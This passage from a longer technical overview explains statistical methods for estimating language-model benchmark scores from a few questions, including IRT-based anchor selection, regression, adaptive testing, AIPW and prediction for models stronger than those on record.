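No estimate is off by more than one question. But the same four models determined the groups, so this is an easy test. A new model that passed Q3 and failed Q7 and Q8 would get credit for all three.

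Maia Polo and colleagues ran into this problem with 40 models that developers had specialized for fields such as biology, finance or code. Grouping questions by which source models answered them correctly gave clearly worse estimates for these models than for ordinary ones. As an alternative, they fit IRT first, then grouped questions with similar fitted values, such as difficulty. Switching to specialized models affected the estimates from those groups only slightly.

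They also used IRT to predict the results on the questions that the target model never saw. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 anchors on a benchmark of 14,000 questions, and its estimated ability implies an average pass probability of 0.64 on the other 13,900. The predicted score is

$$\frac{70 + 0.64 \times 13{,}900}{14{,}000} \approx 64.0\%$$

Nearly all of this number comes from the IRT model, so it will be wrong if the IRT model is wrong. The anchors' weighted average doesn't depend on the IRT curves in the same way, but it is noisy. *tinyBenchmarks* therefore mixes the two and gives the weighted average a share of

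$$\lambda = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + v}$$

where $b$ is the typical error of the IRT prediction and $v$ is the variance of the weighted average. If the IRT prediction is typically off by 2 points and the weighted average has a standard error of 2.2 points, $\lambda$ is 4/(4 + 4.84) ≈ 0.45. With a weighted average of 70%, the final estimate is about 66.7%.

This method used records from 395 models, three quarters of them as source models. It estimated MMLU scores from 100 questions with an average error of about 2 points. Only one of 99 target models had an error above 4 points, and it was an extremely weak model. A random sample would need about 400 questions to get the same average error for a model scoring 50%, so choosing the questions carefully reduced the number needed by roughly a factor of four.

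### How much one question reveals

Anchors are meant to be representative. Another approach is to look for the questions that reveal the most about a model's ability, even if they are nothing like the benchmark as a whole. IRT measures this with Fisher information:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1 - P_j(\theta)\big)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $a_j$ is the question's discrimination and $P_j$ is the probability that the model passes.

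If a question has a discrimination of 2 and its difficulty matches the model's ability, the model has a 50% chance of passing, and the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If the same question is three units too hard, the chance of passing is only 0.25%, and the information drops to 4 × 0.0025 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.01, because we learn almost nothing from a failure we already expected.

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five of the well-matched questions give a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same standard error would take about 2,500 of the badly matched ones.

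High discrimination helps only when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. A blunter question, with a discrimination of 0.5, has an information of 0.037 when it is also three units too hard, nearly four times that of the sharp one. Squaring the discrimination is also risky in practice when there are few source models, because the highest estimates are then partly noise.

*Metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reduced this danger by using the records of more than 5,000 source models on six benchmarks with 28,632 questions in total. The method divides the range of abilities into bands and picks the most informative question for each band, so the test works for both weak and strong models. A smooth curve then converts the results into a predicted score.

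The finished test averages 143 questions per benchmark, about 3% of the total. It reproduced individual benchmark scores with an average error of 1.24 points and the overall score with an error of 0.58 points. A random sample of 143 questions has a standard error of about 4 points at a score of 50%. However, the test relies on 5,000 source models, which hardly anyone has for a new benchmark.

### Relevant questions that don't repeat each other

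Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) argue in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* that estimating a model's full score from a few questions is a familiar statistical problem. The task is to pick a few questions that predict the full score well and fit a regression to them. This let them borrow a selection method from other fields that needs neither IRT nor groups.

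The method relies on mutual information, which measures how much one result reveals about another. A question is relevant if passing it reveals a lot about a model's overall score, and redundant if it mostly repeats what the chosen questions already reveal. The method starts with the most relevant question and keeps adding the one with the highest value of

$$g(j) = \frac{\text{mutual information between question } j \text{ and the full score}}{\text{average mutual information between question } j \text{ and the chosen questions}}$$

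In the toy table, Q7 is redundant once Q3 is in the test, because every model gets the same result on both. The two questions share one bit of information, the most that two pass-or-fail results can share. Q6 shares zero bits with Q3, since half the models that passed Q3 also passed Q6, and so did half of those that failed Q3. That is why Q3 and Q6 together could distinguish all four source models.

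Bowyer and colleagues predicted scores with ridge regression, which gives each question a weight and penalizes large weights to avoid fitting noise. They also tried kernel ridge regression, which takes pairs of questions into account. Suppose a model that fails two particular questions has a predicted score of 30%, passing only the first raises it to 50%, and passing only the second raises it to 45%. For a model that passes both, ordinary ridge regression would have to add the two gains and predict 65%. With a term for the pair, the prediction could be 75% if the source models' records suggest it.

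They tested the methods on seven benchmarks from Hugging Face's leaderboards, with up to 448 models, and six from HELM, with about 80 models. They used 15, 30 or 50 source models and short tests containing 5%, 10% or 15% of each benchmark's questions, and repeated each experiment with five random divisions of the models. The table gives results for the Hugging Face benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the questions. It reports root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than the average error does.

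| How the questions were chosen | How the score was predicted | Error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and redundancy | Kernel ridge regression | 1.93 | 8.2% |
| Relevance and redundancy | Ridge regression | 2.22 | 8.9% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Kernel ridge regression | 2.31 | 10.0% |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | Weighted average mixed with IRT | 2.35 | 10.2% |
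| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge regression | 2.48 | 11.2% |
| Random sample | Plain average | 3.54 | 11.5% |
| Anchor Points | Weighted average | 4.88 | 12.8% |

A plain random sample would need roughly 27% of each benchmark to get the error down to 1.93. Cutting that to 10% is a real improvement, though a smaller one than *tinyBenchmarks*' 100 questions out of 14,000 might suggest. Even 10% can still be a long test. On MMLU-Pro it is about 1,200 questions, enough for a random sample to have a standard error below 1.5 points.

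### Why the prediction step matters as much

The top two rows of the table use the same questions. Changing only the prediction formula cut the error from 2.22 to 1.93 points, or 13%. Keeping kernel ridge regression but replacing the best of 10,000 random question sets with one chosen by the relevance method cut the error by a similar amount, from 2.31 to 1.93 points.

The weighted average used with Anchor Points (2023) did worse than a random sample. This may be because 30 source models are too few to form reliable groups, or because the weights can be very uneven. If one anchor represents 10% of the benchmark, one chance mistake on it lowers the estimate by 10 points. A regression can give less weight to such a question. Bowyer and colleagues found that refitting the Anchor Points questions with kernel ridge regression improved the results considerably, so the groups were more useful than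 the weighted average suggested.

A good formula also allows a freer choice of questions. The relevance method mostly picks questions of medium difficulty, because models differ most on those. A strong model might pass 95% of them but score 80% on the full benchmark, so the plain average would be 15 points too high. Regression corrects for this because it is fitted to the source models' short-test results and full scores.

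With very few source models, the relevance method identifies relevant questions poorly, and the broader selection of *tinyBenchmarks* then gives lower errors. On summarization tasks, where each answer gets a graded score instead of a pass or fail, the relevance method was not consistently better than searching through 10,000 random sets. *SparseEval*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, treats question selection as an optimization problem in which only a few questions may be used.

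The source models don't have to include relatives of the target model. When Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, from the source models and then predicted its members' scores, the best method's error was 1.92 points, compared with 1.90 in the ordinary test. Earlier comparisons showed that models in the same family share mistakes, but this apparently has little effect on the prediction. All these figures are for target models whose scores fall within the source models' range.

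### Letting each answer choose the next question

A fixed short test gives every model the same questions, so some will be too easy or too hard for any particular model. An adaptive test instead selects each question based on the answers so far, as some human exams already do.

Suppose a pool contains questions with difficulties spaced 0.25 apart, all with a discrimination of 2. Before the model answers any questions, its estimated ability is 0, with a standard error of 1. Since the discriminations are equal, the most informative question is always the unused one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

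| Question | Estimate before | Difficulty chosen | Result | Estimate after | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | fail | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 | pass | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.75 | fail | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A correct answer raises the estimate of the model's ability and leads to a harder question, while a wrong answer lowers it and leads to an easier one. The test therefore converges on the model's level and skips questions with a difficulty of −3 or +3. Questions in a real pool differ in discrimination, so a highly discriminating question slightly off the model's level can be more informative than a weakly discriminating one exactly at that level.

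In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models. They fitted IRT to the records of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. An adaptive test suits this use because a model needs much harder questions late in training than it does early on.

The two main measures of the results are rank distance and variation, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on the short test is from its rank on a different benchmark of the same capability, such as the science questions of ARC Challenge when the short test comes from MMLU. Variation is how much the estimate jumps up and down between successive training points, relative to the overall improvement.

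| Measure | Questions | Random, plain average | Random, IRT ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptive questions did almost as well as 500 random ones on both measures. The middle column separates the effect of IRT scoring from that of adaptive question selection. Most of the improvement in rank distance came from replacing the plain average with an IRT ability estimate, even for randomly chosen questions. The smoother training curves came mainly from choosing questions adaptively.

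The adaptive tests also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys. Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 such questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random samples of the same size. Questions with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination, so the information formula gives them low values and the adaptive tests rarely select them.

An adaptive test can also stop as soon as its estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model on one benchmark, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. No single number of questions suits every model, or even the same model at different times.

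None of these results measures how accurately the test predicts the full score, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.93 points above. Adaptive tests also have practical drawbacks. The software has to mark each answer before choosing the next question, so it can't send all the questions at once. Two models may also answer mostly different questions, which rules out the paired comparison that made the estimate of the gap between models A and B so much more precise.

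### Adaptive tests of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the error on the full score, using their eight safety benchmarks. They fitted IRT to a random three quarters of their models, tested the rest, and repeated this 20 times. A regression turned each short test's results into a predicted full score. They applied the same regression to the random tests they used as a baseline, which makes this comparison fairer than most.

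About ten adaptively chosen questions gave errors 18–34% lower than ten randomly chosen ones on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 questions, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Random questions would catch up because an adaptive test asks the most informative questions first, so later ones add less. An adaptive test is also designed to measure a single ability, whereas the full score includes questions that measure something else. A random sample comes to resemble the full benchmark as it grows, but an adaptive sample may not.

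The researchers also predicted a combined score for all eight benchmarks, after reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores to match the other refusal tests. The adaptive test's advantage lasted longer here. With 25 questions, its error was 22% lower than that of a test of randomly chosen questions, which needed about 55 questions to match it. Past 100 questions, there was no clear difference between the two.

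Random sampling and a regression are enough to reduce the original collection of 5,255 questions to 55, and adaptive selection then reduces the number to 25.

Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores helped more than any method of choosing questions. With 25 random questions, the correlation between the predicted and real rankings rose from 0.65 for the plain average of the eight benchmarks to 0.82 after the reversal, which stopped the scores from partly cancelling each other out.

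Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found similarly mixed results on six safety benchmarks. They ranked ten held-out models at a time and accepted a short test if its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the full test's ranking. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows models to be a little over one place off.

On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions, the adaptive test needed only six. Six random questions gave a correlation of 0.73, but 38 gave 0.93. On SafetyBench, about 556 random questions were enough, while the adaptive test had a correlation of only 0.82 after 3,000. On HarmBench, 17 random questions did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones, which seems to conflict with the advantage that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found for adaptive testing on that benchmark. The two groups used different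 models and different versions of the benchmark, and one measured rankings while the other measured scores, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much the questions' discriminations vary before choosing a method. An adaptive test can find the few questions that discriminate far better than the rest, so it helps less when all of them discriminate about equally well. They call this a rule of thumb, and SafetyBench is a reason not to rely on it, since its discriminations vary more than those of almost any other benchmark they tested.

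### The cost of the source models' records

The quoted savings cover only the target model. Someone first has to run every source model on the full benchmark, and that can take a lot of answers:

| Method | Source data | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| *tinyBenchmarks*, Hugging Face benchmarks | 395 models × about 29,000 questions | about 11.5 million |
| *metabench* | over 5,000 models × 28,632 questions | over 143 million |
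| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | up to 192 models × 5,255 questions | about 1 million |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 models on each of six benchmarks | about 950,000 |

The first two groups got their records free from a public leaderboard because Hugging Face had already paid for the computing. A new or private benchmark has no such records.

Suppose a company runs the full benchmark on 30 source models so that it can use the best method of Bowyer and colleagues, which then needs only 10% of the questions for each target model. Compared with running the full benchmark, the method saves 90% of a run per target model, so it takes 34 target models to make up for the 30 initial runs. But a random sample of 27% of the questions would give about the same error without any source models. Compared with that, the method saves only 17% of a run per target model, and making up for the initial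 runs takes about 175 target models.

That is plausible for a company that tests its models throughout training. Three training runs would be enough if they had as many test points as those in the Fluid Benchmarking experiments. Vivek and colleagues argue the same for their own method, and add that the source models can be cheap models run on local computers even when the target models are expensive.

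The trade-off is much worse for the safety benchmarks. The adaptive test of the combined score saves about 30 questions per model compared with an equally accurate random test, so it would take more than 33,000 target models to save a million answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the records to study what the benchmarks measure and to audit individual models, so the savings from the short test needn't justify the whole collection. But collecting records on that scale isn't worthwhile just to shorten a 55-question test to 25. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise say that fitting IRT may not be worth the effort for a one-off evaluation or a benchmark with few questions.

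## Do the shortcuts work for a model better than all those on record?

Developers often want a quick estimate for a model they have just trained, and usually hope it is better than all its predecessors. If it is, every source model is weaker than the target. Outside researchers have the same problem because public records go out of date. A leading model of late 2026 is probably stronger than every model in Hugging Face's files.

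Most tests of the methods in the previous section required only interpolation, which is easier than extrapolating to a model better than all those on record. Researchers split one pool of models into source and target models, so the target models' performance fell within the source models' range.

### Why a regression underestimates a stronger model

Suppose the source models score 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the short test has 50 random questions. Luck typically shifts a result on this test by about 7 points. A model from this group that gets 50% on the short test was probably a bit lucky, so the regression that best fits the source models discounts the result:

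$$\text{predicted score} = 40 + 0.68 \times (\text{short-test result} - 40)$$

The slope of 0.68 is the variance of the real scores divided by the variance of the short-test results, or 100/(100 + 48). A short-test result of 50% gives a predicted score of about 47%. For models like the source models, this adjustment reduces the typical error from 6.9 points to 5.7.

Now suppose a new model's real score is 80%. It will get about 80% on the short test too, but the regression will predict 67%. The regression lowers the score to correct for luck, but this model's score wasn't due to luck, so the prediction is 13 points too low.

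Bowyer and colleagues saw a mild version of this even in interpolation, where their best method tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest.

Questions that every source model failed cause another problem. In the toy table from the first section, all four models failed Q4. A column of zeros can't improve a ridge regression's fit, so Q4 gets a weight of exactly zero, and a new model that passes it gets no credit. On a hard benchmark, such questions may be the ones that set the new model apart, and lengthening the short test would just add more of them with zero weight.

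Careful question selection can make predictions worse for a much stronger model. Such a model might pass all the medium-difficulty questions that the relevance method favours, and the regression would then predict the same score whether its real score was 80% or 95%. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their short tests on models much better or worse than the source models.

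### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the size of this problem in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using records from 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Eighteen test language, and the other is ImageNet, a collection of 50,000 labelled photographs. Each target model answered only 50 questions.

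The interpolation experiments used a random 75% of the models as source models to predict the rest. The extrapolation experiments used the weaker half as source models and the top 30% as target models, leaving out the 20% in between. Each experiment ran 100 times, and the table gives the average error in points.

| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
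| Random sample, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso (regression that also picks the questions) | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Questions and regression optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| *tinyBenchmarks*, IRT only | 3.5 | 5.1 |
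| *tinyBenchmarks*, IRT mixed with weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In interpolation, fitting a ridge regression to random questions cut the error from 4.8 points to 2.9. In extrapolation, the same method had an error of 13.6 points, about three times that of the plain average. The plain average did about equally well in both tests because it doesn't use the source models.

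Asking more questions helped the regression much less than the plain average. Going from 50 questions to 200 cut the plain average's error in extrapolation from 4.6 points to 2.0, but the regression's only from 13.6 to 11.1. If the regression's error came mainly from luck in the choice of questions, four times as many should have roughly halved it. The regression is instead consistently wrong, as one would expect if it gives too little credit for questions that the source models failed.

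However, the mixed version of *tinyBenchmarks*, also a fitted method, had an error of only 4.7 points, about the same as the plain average. This may be because IRT can represent a model better than any on record by giving it a higher ability. But the plain average doesn't require source records, so merely matching it hardly justifies the effort of collecting them.

The extrapolation test is also rather harsh because it leaves out the 20% of models just below the target group. When a company releases a new model, the record often includes the best recent models. Zhang and colleagues ran a test without this gap on ImageNet, using only source models with accuracy below 80%. The regression still beat the plain average for target models below 80%, but its predictions were much worse for models above 80%.

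For nearly every method except the plain average, errors also tended to be larger when the target model resembled the source models less, as measured by chance-corrected agreement. Some of this may just reflect differences in ability, since a difference in scores limits how high that agreement can be.

### Is it better to ask twice as many questions?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beat a random sample of twice the size, even in interpolation. This would count heavily against the methods, since doubling a 50-question test adds only 50 questions.

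Their average errors support the advice to just ask more questions in extrapolation, when the target is likely to be a new best model. The best method had an error of 4.0 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had an error of 3.1 with 100. But in interpolation, three of the regression methods had errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had an error of 3.3 with 100. So a regression can reduce error more than doubling the sample does when the target model resembles the source models.

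### AIPW

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) clearly beat the plain average in extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a statistical method for missing data. It uses the source models to check whether the random questions were unusually hard or easy, then adjusts the target model's result accordingly.

The ordinary regression learns from the source models how short-test results relate to full scores. AIPW instead fits a separate regression for each target model, relating its passes and fails on the questions it has answered to the source models' results on the same questions. That regression can then predict the target model's result on every question in the benchmark, including those the model hasn't answered.

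Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions and the target model has answered a random $n$ of them. Its full score is a weighted average of its results on the two parts:

$$s = \frac{n}{N}\,\bar{y}_{\text{asked}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\,\bar{y}_{\text{unasked}}$$

We know $\bar{y}_{\text{asked}}$ but not $\bar{y}_{\text{unasked}}$. The obvious substitute is the average prediction for the unasked questions, $\bar{p}_{\text{unasked}}$, but the predictions may be too high or too low. The asked questions show by how much, because we have both predictions and real results for them. AIPW assumes that the error is the same on the unasked questions:

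$$\bar{y}_{\text{unasked}} \approx \bar{p}_{\text{unasked}} + (\bar{y}_{\text{asked}} - \bar{p}_{\text{asked}})$$

Putting this into the first equation gives the estimate:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{y}_{\text{asked}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\,(\bar{p}_{\text{unasked}} - \bar{p}_{\text{asked}})$$

Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% right. The predictions average 62% on those 50 questions and 66% on the other 950. They were 2 points too high on the first 50, so the best guess for the other 950 is 64%. The estimated full score is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 64% = 63.8%.

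The plain average would have been 60%. AIPW adds 3.8 points because the source models' records suggest that the 50 questions were harder than the rest.

Only the difference between the two average predictions affects the result. If all the predictions were 10 points lower, averaging 52% and 56%, the estimate would still be 63.8%. This protects AIPW from the ordinary regression's main failure, which is to underestimate a strong model uniformly.

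Even poor predictions don't systematically push the AIPW estimate up or down if the asked questions are a random sample, because across many such samples the asked questions are on average no harder or easier than the unasked ones. If the predictions are the same for every question, the difference is zero and AIPW gives the plain average.

But we also can't use poor predictions to judge whether the sample was unusually hard, so they do little to improve the estimate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the real results, and the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most about $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.7 would lower the typical error by up to 29%, and a correlation of 0.5 by up to 13%.

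The measured gains were close to those two figures. Averaged over the benchmarks, AIPW lowered the error by 30% in interpolation and 13% in extrapolation. The gain in extrapolation is consistent but small. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the plain average could achieve the same reduction in error, from 4.6 points to 4.0, with about 66 questions instead of 50. With 200 questions, the gain in extrapolation was only 2%.

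### Stronger source models help, but not enough

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test on the seven Hugging Face benchmarks, with 30 source models and short tests containing 10% of the questions. The target models were again the top 30%. They drew the source models from either the weakest 50% or the weakest 70%, and using the weakest 70% leaves no gap between the source and target models. The table gives average errors in points, next to those from the ordinary test, in which the source models cover the full range.

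| Method | Full range | Weakest 70% | Weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance method, kernel ridge regression | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 3.77 | 7.52 | 9.04 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 |

The best method in the ordinary test became the worst of these five when all the source models were weaker. Closing the gap between the groups reduced its error from 10.54 points to 7.58, still more than twice the error of the plain average. So leaving out the models in the middle only partly explains the failures that Zhang and colleagues found.

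When the source models came from the weakest half, the relevance method also ranked target models less accurately, putting 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% in the ordinary test. The plain average and AIPW each got about 12% wrong. AIPW had the lowest error in both extrapolation tests, but its lead over the plain average was small enough to be due to chance.

Bowyer and colleagues say their method is for cases where the source models resemble the target model, such as comparing versions of a model during training or running experiments on models that aren't at the frontier. But someone testing a new model may not know whether it resembles the source models.

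This problem is easier to handle when the questions are drawn at random, because the same answers can go into a plain average, a regression or AIPW. A plain average well above every source model's score is a good reason to distrust the regression. This check doesn't work with questions chosen for relevance, because their plain average isn't a fair estimate of the full score.

The plain average also gets more precise as models approach a perfect score. With 400 random questions, its standard error falls from 2.5 points at a score of 50% to 1.5 points at 90%.

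### Predicting newly released models from their other scores

Developers usually publish a new model's scores on some benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses those scores to predict the missing ones. Its system, BenchPress, works from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23% of the cells contain a score, and it needs no question-level records.

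BenchPress first converts each percentage $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, which has no upper limit. A prediction can therefore be higher than every score on record without passing 100% when BenchPress converts it back. It then predicts each missing value from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and a correction based on two numbers per model and two per benchmark. Using two predicted hidden scores best.

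To imitate a real release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The typical model's median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

These figures make BenchPress look more accurate than it is, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 25 known scores and ten of them are revealed. The median of the 25 errors is the thirteenth smallest, but ten of the errors are zero because those scores were revealed, so the median is only the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. With one revealed score, this has little effect on the median, so 9.20 points is the most trustworthy of the three figures.

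New models also aren't necessarily better than all the older ones. BenchPress did worse when the models it learned from were much older than the target, and when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed models whose scores closely tracked the target's. They say that predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone is outside the system's scope. So the test shows that BenchPress can roughly estimate a new model's missing scores, but not that it can do so for a model better than all those it learned from.

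### Using the text of answers to different questions

Both AIPW and the ordinary regression need source models that have answered the same questions as the target model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) removes that requirement by using the text of the answers. Its method turns every question and answer into an embedding, then compares two models' answers, giving more weight to pairs whose questions are similar. For example, comparing an answer about mortgages with one about leases gets more weight than comparing it with one about algebra.

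The comparisons give each model a short vector. To predict the target model's score on a task, the method averages the scores of the five models with the nearest vectors. The table shows average errors, in points, on 18 HELM tasks with 93 models.

| Method | One question per task | Eight questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| Nearest models | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Mix of the two | 12.6 | 7.3 |

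With one question per task, a model answers 18 questions in total, and the nearest models' scores are far more informative than a single pass or fail on each task. With eight questions per task, the plain average of the model's own answers is slightly better than the nearest models' scores alone, and mixing the two is better still. On a second collection of 45 models and 16 tasks, the mix had an error of 6.8 points with one question per task and 5.0 with eight.

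None of these tests involved extrapolation. Helm and colleagues left out every model from the target's developer so the method couldn't rely on close relatives, but the other source models could still be as good as the target. The nearest-model prediction is an average of five known scores, so it can't be higher than the best of them. For a new best model, it would be too low, and only mixing in the model's own results could correct it.

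Helm and colleagues also created the gaps in their data by deleting answers at random. They point out that real gaps depend on things like a model's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do.

### When the record is all ones

If models keep improving, they eventually answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, and the benchmark is then saturated. The best models' correctness records consist almost entirely of ones, and no method of comparing or compressing them can recover differences the records don't contain.

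Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. One model has an ability of 3 and another an ability of 4, which would be a large difference on a harder test. The weaker model answers each question correctly with a probability of 99.75%, and the stronger one with a probability of 99.97%. There is about a 76% chance that both models answer all 100 correctly. Choosing the questions adaptively wouldn't help, because the benchmark has no harder ones to choose from.

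Benchmark saturation is a common problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of it in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The usual remedy is to write a harder benchmark, but that takes time and money, and models may soon saturate the new one too.

The October 2026 study looked for another remedy in the text of correct solutions. If two models solve a programming task, one directly and the other after several false starts, their correctness records for that task are identical. The study tested whether such differences in the solutions predict how well the models do on harder questions.

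They simulated saturation using science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks:

1. They grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. The models from one half-year served as references for predicting those from the next.
2. They called a question saturated if the three best reference models all passed it.
3. They used IRT to measure every model's ability on the remaining, harder questions. This was the number to predict.
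4. The prediction methods saw only correct solutions to saturated questions, along with the reference models' abilities.

In the most successful method, a language model judged which solution in each pair suggested a more capable model. The method then used the reference models to convert these judgments into an ability estimate. For 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target model the average ability of the reference models.

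That is 5.3 times lower, but these are squared errors. In ordinary units of ability, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.17 to 0.51. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes new models are no better on average than those from the previous half-year. Adding the usual improvement to it might have closed part of the gap. Measured separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

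Three simpler methods did much worse than comparing pairs, with errors of 0.86 to 1.01. They used features such as the length of a solution, embeddings of the text, or a judge's score for one solution at a time.

The pairwise method didn't get noticeably worse as the gap between the target models and the best reference model widened, while the errors of the other methods, including the regressions, grew. It also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers hid the reasoning text for that test because developers of closed models usually don't release it. The result is encouraging because hiding the reasoning more than tripled the error on open models in coding, cybersecurity and science.

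But the method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated every reasoning model's ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error, though with so few models the difference could be due to chance.

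The pairwise method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten science and mathematics tests going back to early 2024, including the one for mathematics in early 2026. The method's errors therefore seem to depend less on how much better a new model is than on whether the new model's solutions still relate to its ability as the reference models' solutions did.

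## Can a profile tell which questions a model will get right?

The short tests in the last two sections predict how many questions a model will get right, but someone about to rely on a model's answer to one medical question needs to know whether it will get that question right.

Predicting which questions a model will get right is much harder than predicting its average score, because errors on individual questions cancel out in the average. If a model passes 700 of 1,000 questions, giving every question a 70% chance predicts the total exactly but doesn't help identify which 700 it passes.

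Many practical claims fall in between, such as "this model is reliable on contract law". Here, a model is reliable on a kind of question if it passes at least a stated share of them, such as 95%, and if people can recognize questions of that kind before they see the answer. Without the second condition, every model would trivially count as reliable on "the questions it gets right".

### Scoring predictions about single questions

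Suppose a predictor gives these probabilities for five questions, and then the model answers them:

| Question | Predicted chance of a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | pass |
| 2 | 80% | pass |
| 3 | 60% | fail |
| 4 | 40% | pass |
| 5 | 20% | fail |

One test of the predictor is whether it is well calibrated, meaning that the model passes about 80% of the questions predicted to have an 80% chance of a pass. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into bands and average the gap between the predicted and actual pass rates across the bands. This average is called the expected calibration error, and five questions are far too few to estimate it.

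Another test is whether passes get higher predictions than fails. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pass has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. The three passes and two fails above make six pass-fail pairs. Only questions 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

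A predictor that gave all five questions 60% would be perfectly calibrated here, since the model passed three of the five. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. An aggregate score used as a prediction has the same problem. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and result, is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and the predictions in the table score 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the constant 60%.

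A more practical measure for deciding when to use a model is how many questions it can answer within the user's tolerance for errors. If the model answers only the two questions with the highest predictions, it gets 100% right. With the top three it gets 67%, and with all five 60%. A user who tolerates 20% errors could therefore let the model answer two of the five questions and send the rest to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) calls this 40% the predictably valid region.

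### Predicting success from a question's wording

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for such predictors, which may use the question but not the model's answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues started with 41 models, four ways of turning a question's text into numbers, and three standard classifiers, giving 492 combinations. They trained each classifier on one model's passes and fails on part of MMLU-Pro and tested it on the rest.

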